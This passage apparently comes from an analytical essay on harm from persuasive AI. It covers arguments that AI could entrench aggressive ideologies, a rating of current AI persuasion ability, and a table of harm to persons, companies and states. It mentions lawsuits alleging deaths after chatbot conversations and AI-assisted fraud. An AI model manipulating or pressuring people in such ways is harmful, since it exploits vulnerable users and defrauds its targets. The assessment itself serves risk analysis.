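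Barnes and Kokotajlo worry mainly about ideologies. Children now often reject their parents' beliefs, and converts lose interest. If persuasive AI made beliefs spread more faithfully and last longer, the most aggressive movements would gain most. Their members might then avoid all outside information for fear that rival AI systems would persuade them. Barnes thinks an extreme version could end in lasting authoritarian rule or in groups that can no longer cooperate, and Kokotajlo adds a greater risk of war and revolution.

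This is a plausible way for great harm to develop, but it would take years and, as in Rwanda, involve many other causes.

Linch rates the AI systems of September 2026 below the median professional at persuasion. The levels above that on Linch's scale are the best people in the world and then superhuman persuasion. AI has improved quickly at other tasks, but Barnes's persuader would require a jump of at least two levels, while the companion might need only ordinary charm and a lot of time.

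### Harm to a person, a company and a state

The table below combines the recorded cases with these estimates. The middle column is a judgement about what harm an operator could do with present AI, some skill and favourable conditions, and such harm is not necessarily likely. The last column lists outcomes that an operator could not reliably cause without abilities that nobody has shown, though some could still happen by luck, for example if a forged message arrived at exactly the wrong moment.

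| Target | Harm already seen | Harm plausible with present AI | Harm that needs abilities not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Investment fraud complaints that mention AI average about $145,000. Lawsuits allege deaths after chatbot conversations that no attacker directed. | An operator takes everything a victim owns or can borrow, and repeats this with thousands of people. A vulnerable person harms themselves or someone else after months of targeted pressure. | An operator makes a chosen, healthy person kill, or causes psychosis in them on demand. |
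| Company | Faked executives and lawyers obtained about €95 million from one bank. Binance lost $6.3 billion after people deceived an engineer, with AI playing an unclear part. | A company that can move billions quickly loses them in one theft. A smaller company fails after a large fraud, or a weak bank suffers a run. | An operator secretly steers a sound company's leaders into ruining it, or starts a run on a sound bank whose deposits are insured. |
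| State | Forgeries reached large audiences and impostors reached senior officials. Nobody has shown that AI changed a national result or caused a state to use force. | A campaign changes the result of an election decided by a few hundred or a few thousand votes. A forged threat puts armed forces on alert, or false stories add to violence that others have already organised. | An operator controls what most of a country believes for years, or starts a war between states that can check the evidence and talk to each other. |
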